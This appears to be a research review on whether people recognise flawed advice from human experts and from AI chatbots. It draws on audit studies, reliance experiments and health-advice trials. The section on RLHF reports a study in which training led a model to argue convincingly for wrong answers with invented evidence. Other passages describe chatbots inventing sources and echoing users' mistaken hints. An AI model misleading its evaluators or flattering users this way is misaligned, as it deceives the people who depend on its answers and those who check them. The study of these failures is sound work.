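Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. According to The Journalist's Resource, he was in his twenties and brought a recent X-ray. Fifty of the dentists (28 percent) recommended treatment. Dentists with spare capacity, measured by the wait for the next appointment, were more likely to do so, which fits Darby and Karni's account of idle experts. The published version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* also reports fewer unnecessary recommendations at standard visits when the patient appeared to have a higher socio-economic status.

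A real patient in his place would have had little basis for judging the advice at any single visit, but could have learned much more by comparing dentists. If he had received one of the 50 unnecessary recommendations and then picked another of the 180 dentists at random, he would have had a 73 percent chance of hearing that he needed nothing. Seeing two other dentists instead of one would have raised the chance of hearing it at least once to 93 percent, though he would still have had to decide which dentist to believe.

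Telling a dentist that their advice would be checked was much less effective than checking it. At some visits the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. The rate of unnecessary recommendations was 27 percent at these visits and 29 percent at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that computer repair shops in Austria charged undercover customers about 70 euros on average, and over 80 percent more if they mentioned that insurance would cover the bill. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and inflated working time. A customer can ask to see a part, but she isn't in the workshop to count the hours, and an insured customer has less reason to ask about either.

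In an American study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise, undercover drivers told some garages that they were new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, and told others that they were about to leave. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The prospect of a regular customer lowered the average diagnosis fee, which the customer could see, by about 37 percent, but made no measurable difference to the repairs. A fair fee would therefore have been a poor guide for a newcomer trying to judge a garage's repairs.

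Financial advice is closer to what people ask chatbots for. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained auditors brought different investment portfolios to American advisers. Some portfolios chased funds that had recently done well, which suits advisers who earn more when clients trade. Others held a lot of an employer's stock, and others held cheap, diversified index funds, which leave an adviser less to earn. A later version of the study included more than 450 visits, according to *Financial Advice* (Schoar, 2025).

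Advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when clients already had diversified, low-fee portfolios that this advice could make worse.

Clients who arrived with index funds could have noticed a problem by comparing their old fees with the new ones. But clients who chased returns had no reason to look further, because an expert had agreed with them.

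Life insurance agents in India did even worse. In an audit that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, as few as 5 percent of agents recommended a suitable product. Agents tended to recommend products that paid them higher commissions. When undercover customers mentioned poor advice from another agent, the recommendations improved, either because the agents wanted to look more competent or because they just tried something else.

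Customers who can judge for themselves seem to get different treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to have one of seven major operations. Physicians and their families may also differ from other people in health and preferences, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

None of these audits measured how often customers recognise flawed advice. The undercover customers already knew the right answer, and the researchers didn't ask the experts' ordinary clients whether they had noticed anything. The audits show how much flawed advice there is to recognise and what clues a customer has, but not how often real customers use those clues.

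### How often people find out

Many American patients can read the notes their clinicians write about them. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (2020), Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three health care organisations. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the previous year, 4,830 (21 percent) said they had found a mistake, and 2,043 of those considered it serious. The mistakes patients rated most serious included wrong diagnoses, medical histories and medications.

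This isn't a recognition rate either, because nobody independently checked the notes for mistakes. If every reader's notes contained a mistake, about a fifth of the readers found one. If only half of the readers had mistakes in their notes, about two-fifths of that half found one. Some of the reported mistakes may also have been correct entries that the patient misunderstood or disliked. Only about 22 percent of the invited patients answered the survey, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply.

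Still, the survey shows that laypeople can find errors in expert documents when they know the relevant facts. A patient knows which pills she takes even if she can't judge whether she should take them. Similarly, if Suzy's chatbot had listed the facts it was relying on, she could have seen that it had left out her spouse.

Malpractice claims can be checked against an independent judgement of the care, which the survey lacks. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, physicians reviewed the records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and judged which of them had been injured by negligence. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) reports that 8 of the 280 patients with negligent injuries had filed a malpractice claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the rate was about 1.5 percent.

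Many of the other 272 may have known or suspected that something had gone wrong. People also stay silent because they recover, can't find a lawyer or don't want to sue their doctor. The claim rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate of discovery, and probably far below it. In the terms of Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, the claim rate measures claiming, but discovering a flaw requires only naming and blaming.

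Claims also include false alarms. Of the 47 claims the researchers found in a sample of about 31,000 patients, most didn't involve an injury that the reviewers had attributed to negligence. Reviewers can be wrong, and written records leave things out, but anyone who used claims to count negligent injuries would have missed nearly all of them and included many cases that weren't negligent.

### How long discovery takes

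Fraud investigators keep better records than doctors do of how long a problem lasted, because they need to know when a scheme began in order to calculate the loss. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases of people who defrauded the organisation they worked for. The median scheme had lasted 12 months before it was discovered, and 43 percent were uncovered through tips.

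A year is probably an underestimate of how long fraud lasts, since the 1,921 cases include only schemes that somebody found. The figure may also be a poor guide to personal advice, because employers have accountants, auditors and other staff who might notice missing money, and a retiree using a chatbot usually has none.

To estimate how much fraud goes undetected, researchers need a situation in which nearly all of it is exposed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its former clients had to find new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny. If this scrutiny exposed all the fraud at those companies, and if fraud had been no more common there than elsewhere, then comparing them with other companies shows how much usually stays hidden. The paper estimates that only about one in three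 corporate frauds is normally detected.

The estimate depends on both assumptions, but the method could be useful for advice. Specialists would review all the old conversations of one group of users, who would correspond to Andersen's clients. The flaws the specialists found in the advice could then be compared with those that similar users had found on their own.

The mis-selling of financial products can go unnoticed for much longer than a year. British banks sold payment protection insurance alongside loans and credit cards, mostly between 1990 and 2010. The insurance was meant to cover repayments if borrowers fell ill or lost their jobs, but many buyers could never have claimed on it, and some didn't know they had it. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, estimated that firms had sold as many as 64 million policies. It set a deadline of August 2019 for complaints and advertised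 it widely. Firms have paid back more than £38 billion.

Someone who bought a useless policy in 1995 and complained in 2019 took up to 24 years to discover the problem. She might never have discovered it from her own experience, since a borrower who stays healthy and employed has no reason to claim. Many customers learned of the problem through court cases, news reports, advertisements and companies that handled complaints for a fee. Once the problem was public, a person only had to find out whether she had such a policy and how she had come to buy it.

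### How far the comparison extends to chatbots

A chatbot usually doesn't sell the treatment it recommends, so much of the theory about prices doesn't apply. Economists call this arrangement the separation of diagnosis and treatment, and it has mixed effects even among human experts. In a laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise, having one physician diagnose and another treat reduced overtreatment by 26 percent but increased undertreatment by 19 percent. The overall gain was small and could have been due to chance.

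The companies that make chatbots have an interest in users coming back. An expert can please a customer while harming her, as financial advisers did when they encouraged clients to chase returns. A chatbot can learn to do the same without anyone intending it, if its maker trains it on users' ratings and users prefer answers that agree with them.

Honest experts can also give bad advice. Vranceanu and colleagues include honest misdiagnosis in their model. In their example, one problem in three is serious, and the expert mistakes 20 percent of the mild ones for serious. Out of 300 customers, he correctly identifies the 100 serious problems and wrongly adds 40 of the 200 mild ones, so 29 percent of his serious diagnoses are wrong. A customer with a mild problem who pays for the expensive remedy sees the same thing whether the expert lied or made a mistake.

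Intent affects where errors fall. Athens taxi drivers cheated most where they expected passengers to know least. A chatbot's accidental errors aren't aimed at users who can't check them, so they should be easier to detect on average than a cheat's. But companies are more likely to hear about, and repair, the errors that users notice. After several rounds of repairs, most of the remaining errors could be ones that users don't notice, even though nobody tried to hide them.

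Second opinions may also be less useful with chatbots. Visiting another dentist could have helped the undercover patient, because 130 of the 180 disagreed with the 50 who wanted to treat him. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer because of a gap in its training, the user may get the same answer when she asks again, and so may other users. Another company's chatbot could share the gap if it learned from similar texts. Agreement between two advisers is good evidence when each has made his own diagnosis, but much weaker evidence when they have made the same mistake for the same reason.

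The same repetition makes it more likely that somebody will find the error. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 people the same wrong answer about a pension, and each has a 1 percent chance of discovering this within a year. On average only 5 will, but the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. That person could in principle warn all the others, because they received the same answer. If 500 human advisers had each made a different mistake, a client who found one would have learned nothing about the other 499.

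For that to happen, the person who finds the error has to report it, and somebody has to work out who else received the same advice. Chatbot conversations are mostly private, and users rarely compare answers. It helped buyers of payment protection insurance that their policies shared a name, which journalists and regulators could publicise. A chatbot's wrong answer about pensions has no such name, and the wording may differ for each user. But chatbot conversations usually leave a written record, unlike most conversations with a human adviser. A company that learned of the error could therefore search for other users who received it, if it still had the conversations and was allowed to read them.

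## Experiments on relying too much on AI

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people spot a wrong answer, which the audits couldn't. The experimenters choose questions with known answers, decide when the advice will be wrong and record how each person responds to it.

### The judge and the adviser

The standard design is the judge-advisor framework described earlier, in which a participant answers a question, sees advice that is sometimes wrong, and then gives a final answer. The first answer lets experimenters distinguish people misled by the advice from people who would have made the same mistake without it.

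Fu and Hanaki (2024) used this design in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* Students read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated how much of each article a human had written. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student and could revise their own. The students moved further towards ChatGPT's estimates than towards each other's. Relying on advice improved their accuracy mainly when the advice was good, so they benefited from trusting ChatGPT more because it was better at the task.

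Psychologists had already run many such experiments with statistical formulas as advisers, and the results seemed to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecast better than a human, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, which they called algorithm appreciation. Fu and Hanaki conclude from the later research that aversion is stronger in subjective tasks than in objective ones, and that it weakens when people can make small changes to the algorithm's output.

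The aversion to algorithms that Dietvorst and his colleagues found depends on seeing their mistakes, and people who get personal advice from a chatbot often don't see them. When they got no feedback, participants in the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues found a consistently wrong assistant no less persuasive than a right one.

Experiments with chatbots often don't ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice, because few users write down their view before asking a chatbot. This makes the task more realistic, but the experimenters can't tell whether a participant noticed something wrong with the advice or disagreed with it from the start.

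### What people can tell from an answer

Researchers can often read the probability a language model assigns to its own answer, but users normally don't see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the judgements of 122 people who saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation. The questions came from exams and trivia collections, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

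When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' own probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75 to 78 percent of the time. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the people and 1 for the models. The models' probabilities contained information that would have helped users, but the explanations conveyed little of it. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants who thought they knew a topic well were no better than the others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

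People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. This may be partly because the experimenters chose questions to get a spread from low to high confidence, which meant the models got only 50 to 55 percent right. A participant who expected a model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave the answer and the model's level of confidence, without reasons. People had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Extra length therefore works like a drop in general suspicion, making people more willing to accept good and bad answers alike.

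Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of error directly. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Counting disagreement with Theta as doubt gives these rates:

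| What came with the answer | Recognition rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean participants doubted right answers more often than wrong ones. The experimenters had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

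Explanations made participants doubt Theta's answers less, whether the answers were right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Theta's justification 5.52 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also discouraged further questions that could have helped participants find mistakes. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28 percent when it gave an explanation.

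Sources were the only addition that both raised recognition and lowered false alarms, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people did click, they recognised 37 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 24 percent when they didn't, and doubted 18 percent of the right ones, compared with 25 percent. They also spent about two minutes on the question instead of one. More careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the source may not explain the whole difference.

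The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, point out that chatbots sometimes invent sources or attribute made-up answers to real ones. Some of Theta's users said that links alone made an answer more credible, so false links could make poor advice harder to recognise.

Participants also recognised wrong answers more often when Theta's explanation contradicted itself (30 percent) than when it was consistent (17 percent). For example, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. None of the right answers contained one,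 so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would have made people doubt right answers as well.

### Advisers that are worse than their users

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 participants each read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They knew that a correct final guess on one randomly chosen transcript would earn them $3. The experimenters chose the transcripts so that each participant's AI adviser was right once, twice or three times out of five, and they told half of the participants how accurate their adviser was.

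| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Switched to the AI's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 25.5% | 21.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 25.1% | 13.6% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 44.0% | 17.1% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 47.9% | 24.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 46.2% | 22.9% |

Participants who didn't know how bad the worst adviser was scored almost 5 points lower with it than they had alone. They weren't suspicious of it, because people expected about three of the AI's five guesses to be right, whichever adviser they had. People who knew its accuracy switched less often and scored almost as well as they had alone.

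Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protected people from the bad adviser. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because both groups ended up equally accurate. The informed group had started out less accurate, before either group knew anything about the AI, so it had fewer correct answers to lose by switching. The evidence for disclosure is stronger with the adviser that was right 40 percent of the time, where informed participants started only 2 points ahead and finished more than 6 points ahead.

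Even informed participants made poor use of what they knew. With three contestants, an AI that is right only 20 percent of the time does worse than chance. Participants could have been right 40 percent of the time by ruling out the AI's choice and picking at random between the other two, but the informed group was right only 25 percent of the time.

People working alone did worst on the transcripts given to the worst adviser, getting 28 percent correct compared with 41 and 37 percent on the other two sets. With five transcripts in each set, this could be a coincidence. But if the cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too, users will be least able to judge for themselves in the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

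### When training rewards approval

Developers often train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This makes the model more likely to produce answers that raters approve of, which may include wrong answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model on human feedback affects the people who check its answers. They hired 35 evaluators to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories. Each answer came with an argument, and the evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct, too little time to read the whole story. They doubted or rejected 59 percent of the wrong answers the model gave before the training, but only 35 percent of those it gave afterwards. When the reward was based on general user preferences instead,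 the rate fell from 53 to 30 percent. Ten students who checked computer programs caught 70 percent of the faulty ones written before the training and 52 percent of those written after it. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, and the evaluators spent at least as much time checking as before.

The model's mistakes were harder to spot after the training. Before it, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs also became harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

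Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later went through the code and reported serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model could rarely have found the right answer. The automated judge that rewarded the model hadn't seen the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right.

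When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer became less accurate as its rewards rose. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They agree that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and add that training on users' feedback has led to this in real products.

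The original experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing, but better evidence of how this affects people when it happens. With the more convincing answers, evaluators who were paid extra for correct judgements tried just as hard, but the share of errors they caught was about 20 percentage points lower.

### Remedies compared

A general warning that chatbots make mistakes can help people recognise more poor advice but also lead them to mistake more good advice for poor, as in the earlier example. Telling people which answers to doubt is a better remedy.

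Expressing uncertainty can help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used explanations that began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever its real confidence. They then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the standard explanations.

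Yet their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Across all the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 percent of the time. They could sense that an answer might be wrong but didn't know a better one. Doubting an answer earns no credit on a quiz, but outside the laboratory a user with doubts can ask someone who knows more.

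Telling people how accurate an AI is gives them more precise information than a general warning, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. In the game-show experiment, this information made people less likely to switch to the guesses of the two weaker advisers. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't report separately how often people rejected the AI's right and wrong guesses, so disclosure may have made people more cautious in general without helping them tell right guesses from wrong ones.

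Designers can also require users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This gives users something to compare the advice with, but they may also defend a wrong answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found both effects in the ten datasets they analysed, where people who disagreed with the AI rejected most of its bad advice but also most of its good advice.

Studies have produced mixed results on whether AI advice helps more before or after people form their own judgement. Fu and Hanaki describe an experiment in which physicians did best when the AI's advice came after their own first diagnosis. In a study summarised by Bhattacharya and colleagues, people watched videos of game-show contestants and predicted who would cooperate, with help from an algorithm that flagged the likely outcome. The flags helped more when people saw them before the video than after it. People who have already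 made up their minds may ignore late advice, which helps them only if the advice is bad.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested requiring people to give their own answer first and delaying the AI's suggestion. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they simply saw the AI's explanation. That means a higher recognition rate, but it doesn't by itself show what happened to false alarms, where people reject good advice. People also liked these designs less, which gives a company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot a reason not to use them.

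Asking the same chatbot again is the easiest way to get a second opinion, but probably the least useful. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants then went through the same questions again, using prompts such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they moved from a wrong answer to the right one, twice after ChatGPT had changed its own answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

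Discussion with other people can help more. One study in Fu and Hanaki's review found that experts and laypeople both spotted AI-written text better after a group discussion than on their own.

### From quizzes to personal advice

Quiz experiments could overstate how often people recognise bad advice. Participants know they are being tested, and questions about their confidence after every answer remind them that it could be wrong, a reminder chatbot users don't get. The experiments could also understate how often people recognise bad advice. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the internet, and little depended on their answers, whereas someone deciding about her pension can look things up and has far more reason to.

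The errors also differ. A wrong quiz answer contains a false statement that readers can check against a source. Suzy's chatbot erred by leaving out her spouse, so a link to an accurate page on claiming ages wouldn't have exposed the flaw. Expressed uncertainty wouldn't have helped much either, because a model can express confidence in its answer to the question as posed without having asked about the spouse. The remedies that work in quizzes are probably least effective against omissions.

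A quiz also counts both kinds of error equally. Suppose that 5 percent of a chatbot's answers are flawed and that users respond to them as they did to Theta's. Adding explanations to 1,000 bare answers would prevent about 105 needless doubts, but also about 2 justified ones. That would greatly improve a quiz score. But if a missed flaw does more harm than about 45 needless doubts, users would be better off without the explanations. This could easily be true when a needless doubt leads to a phone call but a missed flaw loses the user part of a pension.

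The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer plain factual errors. If newer models also contradict themselves less often, users will lose one of the few cues that helped participants judge Theta's answers.

Finally, participants had only a few minutes with each answer. Kim and colleagues' experiment typically took 15 minutes in total, and the game-show experiment took 29. Both would count a participant who realised the next morning that an answer was wrong as having missed the error.

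## Experiments with health advice

Physicians can judge a health answer before anyone acts on it, so researchers can test whether laypeople doubt the answers that physicians reject. These experiments use written cases or other people's questions, because giving bad advice to people who are ill would be unethical.

### Answers graded by physicians

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients, and generated new answers with the language model GPT-3. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high accuracy if no physician chose no and at most two chose maybe. This gave 56 percent high-accuracy answers and 44 percent low-accuracy answers.

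The researchers selected 30 answers of each kind, added 30 by HealthTap's doctors, and showed each participant ten of the 90 at random. They ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In one, participants judged whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, no better than chance.

In another experiment, 96 participants judged the answers without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

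| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfactory | Would follow it | Would seek medical attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 | 3.66 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 | 3.42 |

If calling an answer invalid counts as doubting it, participants had a recognition rate of 13 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. This gap could be due to chance. Their criterion was about 1.4, so they leaned strongly towards accepting the answers.

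Participants were almost as willing to follow low-accuracy answers as high-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people would follow potentially harmful advice and seek medical attention they didn't need. The evidence for unnecessary visits is weak, because participants were about as likely to seek medical attention after a high-accuracy answer as after a low-accuracy one. The physicians also hadn't judged whether the patients needed care.

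In the remaining experiment, the researchers told 100 participants that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. The same calculation gives a d′ between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the label. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them (4.55, compared with 4.10 for the AI label), but the label made no clear difference to how much they trusted low-accuracy answers.

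This version of GPT-3 is older than ChatGPT, and its answers averaged only about 40 words. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to apply to newer models, but they didn't test any.

Rating an answer also differs from acting on it. The participants weren't ill, and for the questionnaire they had to imagine asking their doctor, which may have made them more willing to follow the advice. A real patient might take more care, or be frightened enough to act at once.

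### Recognising errors about different symptoms

Laypeople did much better in the survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The 115 participants, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judged 15 chatbot answers about five health problems, with two accurate answers and one inaccurate answer for each problem. Participants disagreed that the advice was accurate for 58 percent of the inaccurate answers and 14 percent of the accurate ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Counting neutral replies as doubts raises the rates to 77 and 25 percent but hardly changes d′.

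The design probably made the errors easier to find. An AI had written the inaccurate answers on request, so their errors may have been cruder than a model's ordinary mistakes. Participants could also compare three answers to the same problem and go back to change their ratings, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one answer.

| Problem | Recognition rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
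| Chest pain | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 13% | 0.9 |
| Rash | 58% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 23% | 1.3 |
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 1.9 |

Participants were least likely to doubt the inaccurate answers about chest pain and headache, both of which can signal an emergency. However, they usually recognised the bad advice about a child's fever, which can also be urgent. Each problem had only one inaccurate answer, so its wording may matter as much as the symptom.

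Older people, people who felt confident about health information and people who had used chatbots for medical advice trusted the answers about as much as everyone else did. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared laypeople with physicians on newer models. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions that people had posted on Reddit. The physicians' ratings of accuracy and urgency distinguished between the models, while the laypeople's ratings of how trustworthy, clear and actionable the answers were barely did. The study didn't ask the laypeople about urgency, and they might have noticed a difference if it had.

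Medical training helps people recognise poor AI advice, but not reliably. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 experiment, physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. When their first answer was right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65 percent of the time. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64 percent of the time. If refusing to switch counts as doubting the advice, d′ is about 0.7.

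The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they resisted 35 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 92 percent otherwise. They also adopted more of the right advice, 77 percent compared with 34 percent. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 when they saw a supporting source and 1.0 when they did not. Physicians who were already convinced by the answer may have been more likely to see support in the source, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

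### Where conversations fail

In all these experiments, participants read answers that had already been written. Real users have to describe their symptoms first, and may leave out an important one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied whole conversations in a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants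 then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent and less than 44.2 percent of cases, respectively. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47 percent of the control group did.

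In the conversation transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 percent of the time. So in roughly a quarter of cases, the model could have named one but didn't. In at least another third, the model did name one, but the user's final answer didn't include any relevant condition.

A user can fail in either of these ways without missing a flaw in the advice. Someone who hears about meningitis and leaves it off the list, for example, has failed to adopt a good suggestion. To measure whether users recognise poor advice, researchers need to know what they did with bad suggestions.

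The chatbots in the trial suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. If everything on their lists came from the chatbot, users left out about 44 percent of the wrong suggestions and 32 percent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. This estimate is rough because users could add their own ideas or leave out a condition without doubting it.

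The trial provides no similar estimate for urgency, because Bean and colleagues scored the level of care users chose, not the level the chatbot recommended in each conversation. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two users with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The user who got the dangerous advice had no reason to think that leaving out this detail had changed it.

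Some errors were easier to catch. One chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line to someone in Britain. In another conversation, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, and the user steered it back to the right answer. One user withheld a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it.

Users can also introduce the error themselves. Some asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. Afolabi and colleagues tested newer models by adding a hint to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose it 74 to 85 percent of the time, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. A user who suggests the wrong cause may therefore get it back as what looks like independent advice, and will find it hard to doubt an answer she already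 believed.

Using another language model to play the patient could avoid the cost of human participants, but it would be an unsafe basis for estimating a recognition rate. When Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than people did. Their scores on the different scenarios also didn't predict which ones people would find hard.

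The trial ran in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Its participants were acting out someone else's symptoms, so they couldn't check themselves for a stiff neck, and they didn't feel the fear or pain that might send a real patient to hospital.

### Conversational style and checking

A friendly manner can make false health advice more convincing. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 American adults that they were testing a new AI health assistant, but its replies followed a script containing false claims. One was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

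Half of the design used a more conversational assistant, which greeted users, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, according to a Russian newspaper report (Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, 2026). Participants found its false claims more credible than those of the plainer version. They were less likely to see it as a machine incapable of human judgement, but didn't consider it more accurate or objective.

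The researchers also varied whether participants could check the claims. Some had no way to check, some saw only a cue about verification, some had to click a button to check before continuing, and some could choose whether to click it. The cue alone made little difference. Of the 122 people who had a choice, 61 checked. People who checked found the information less credible and were less likely to accept the false claims. Sceptical people may be more likely to check when checking is optional, so the required check is a fairer test of its effect.

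Every participant received false information, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate or d′, and checking may only have made people more suspicious in general. The claims stayed on screen for only about eight seconds, according to Век.

Fewer people may check an answer when there is no button next to it. In a survey reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), only 12 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information had cross-checked it, while 30 had followed the advice.

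### Who decides that an answer is flawed

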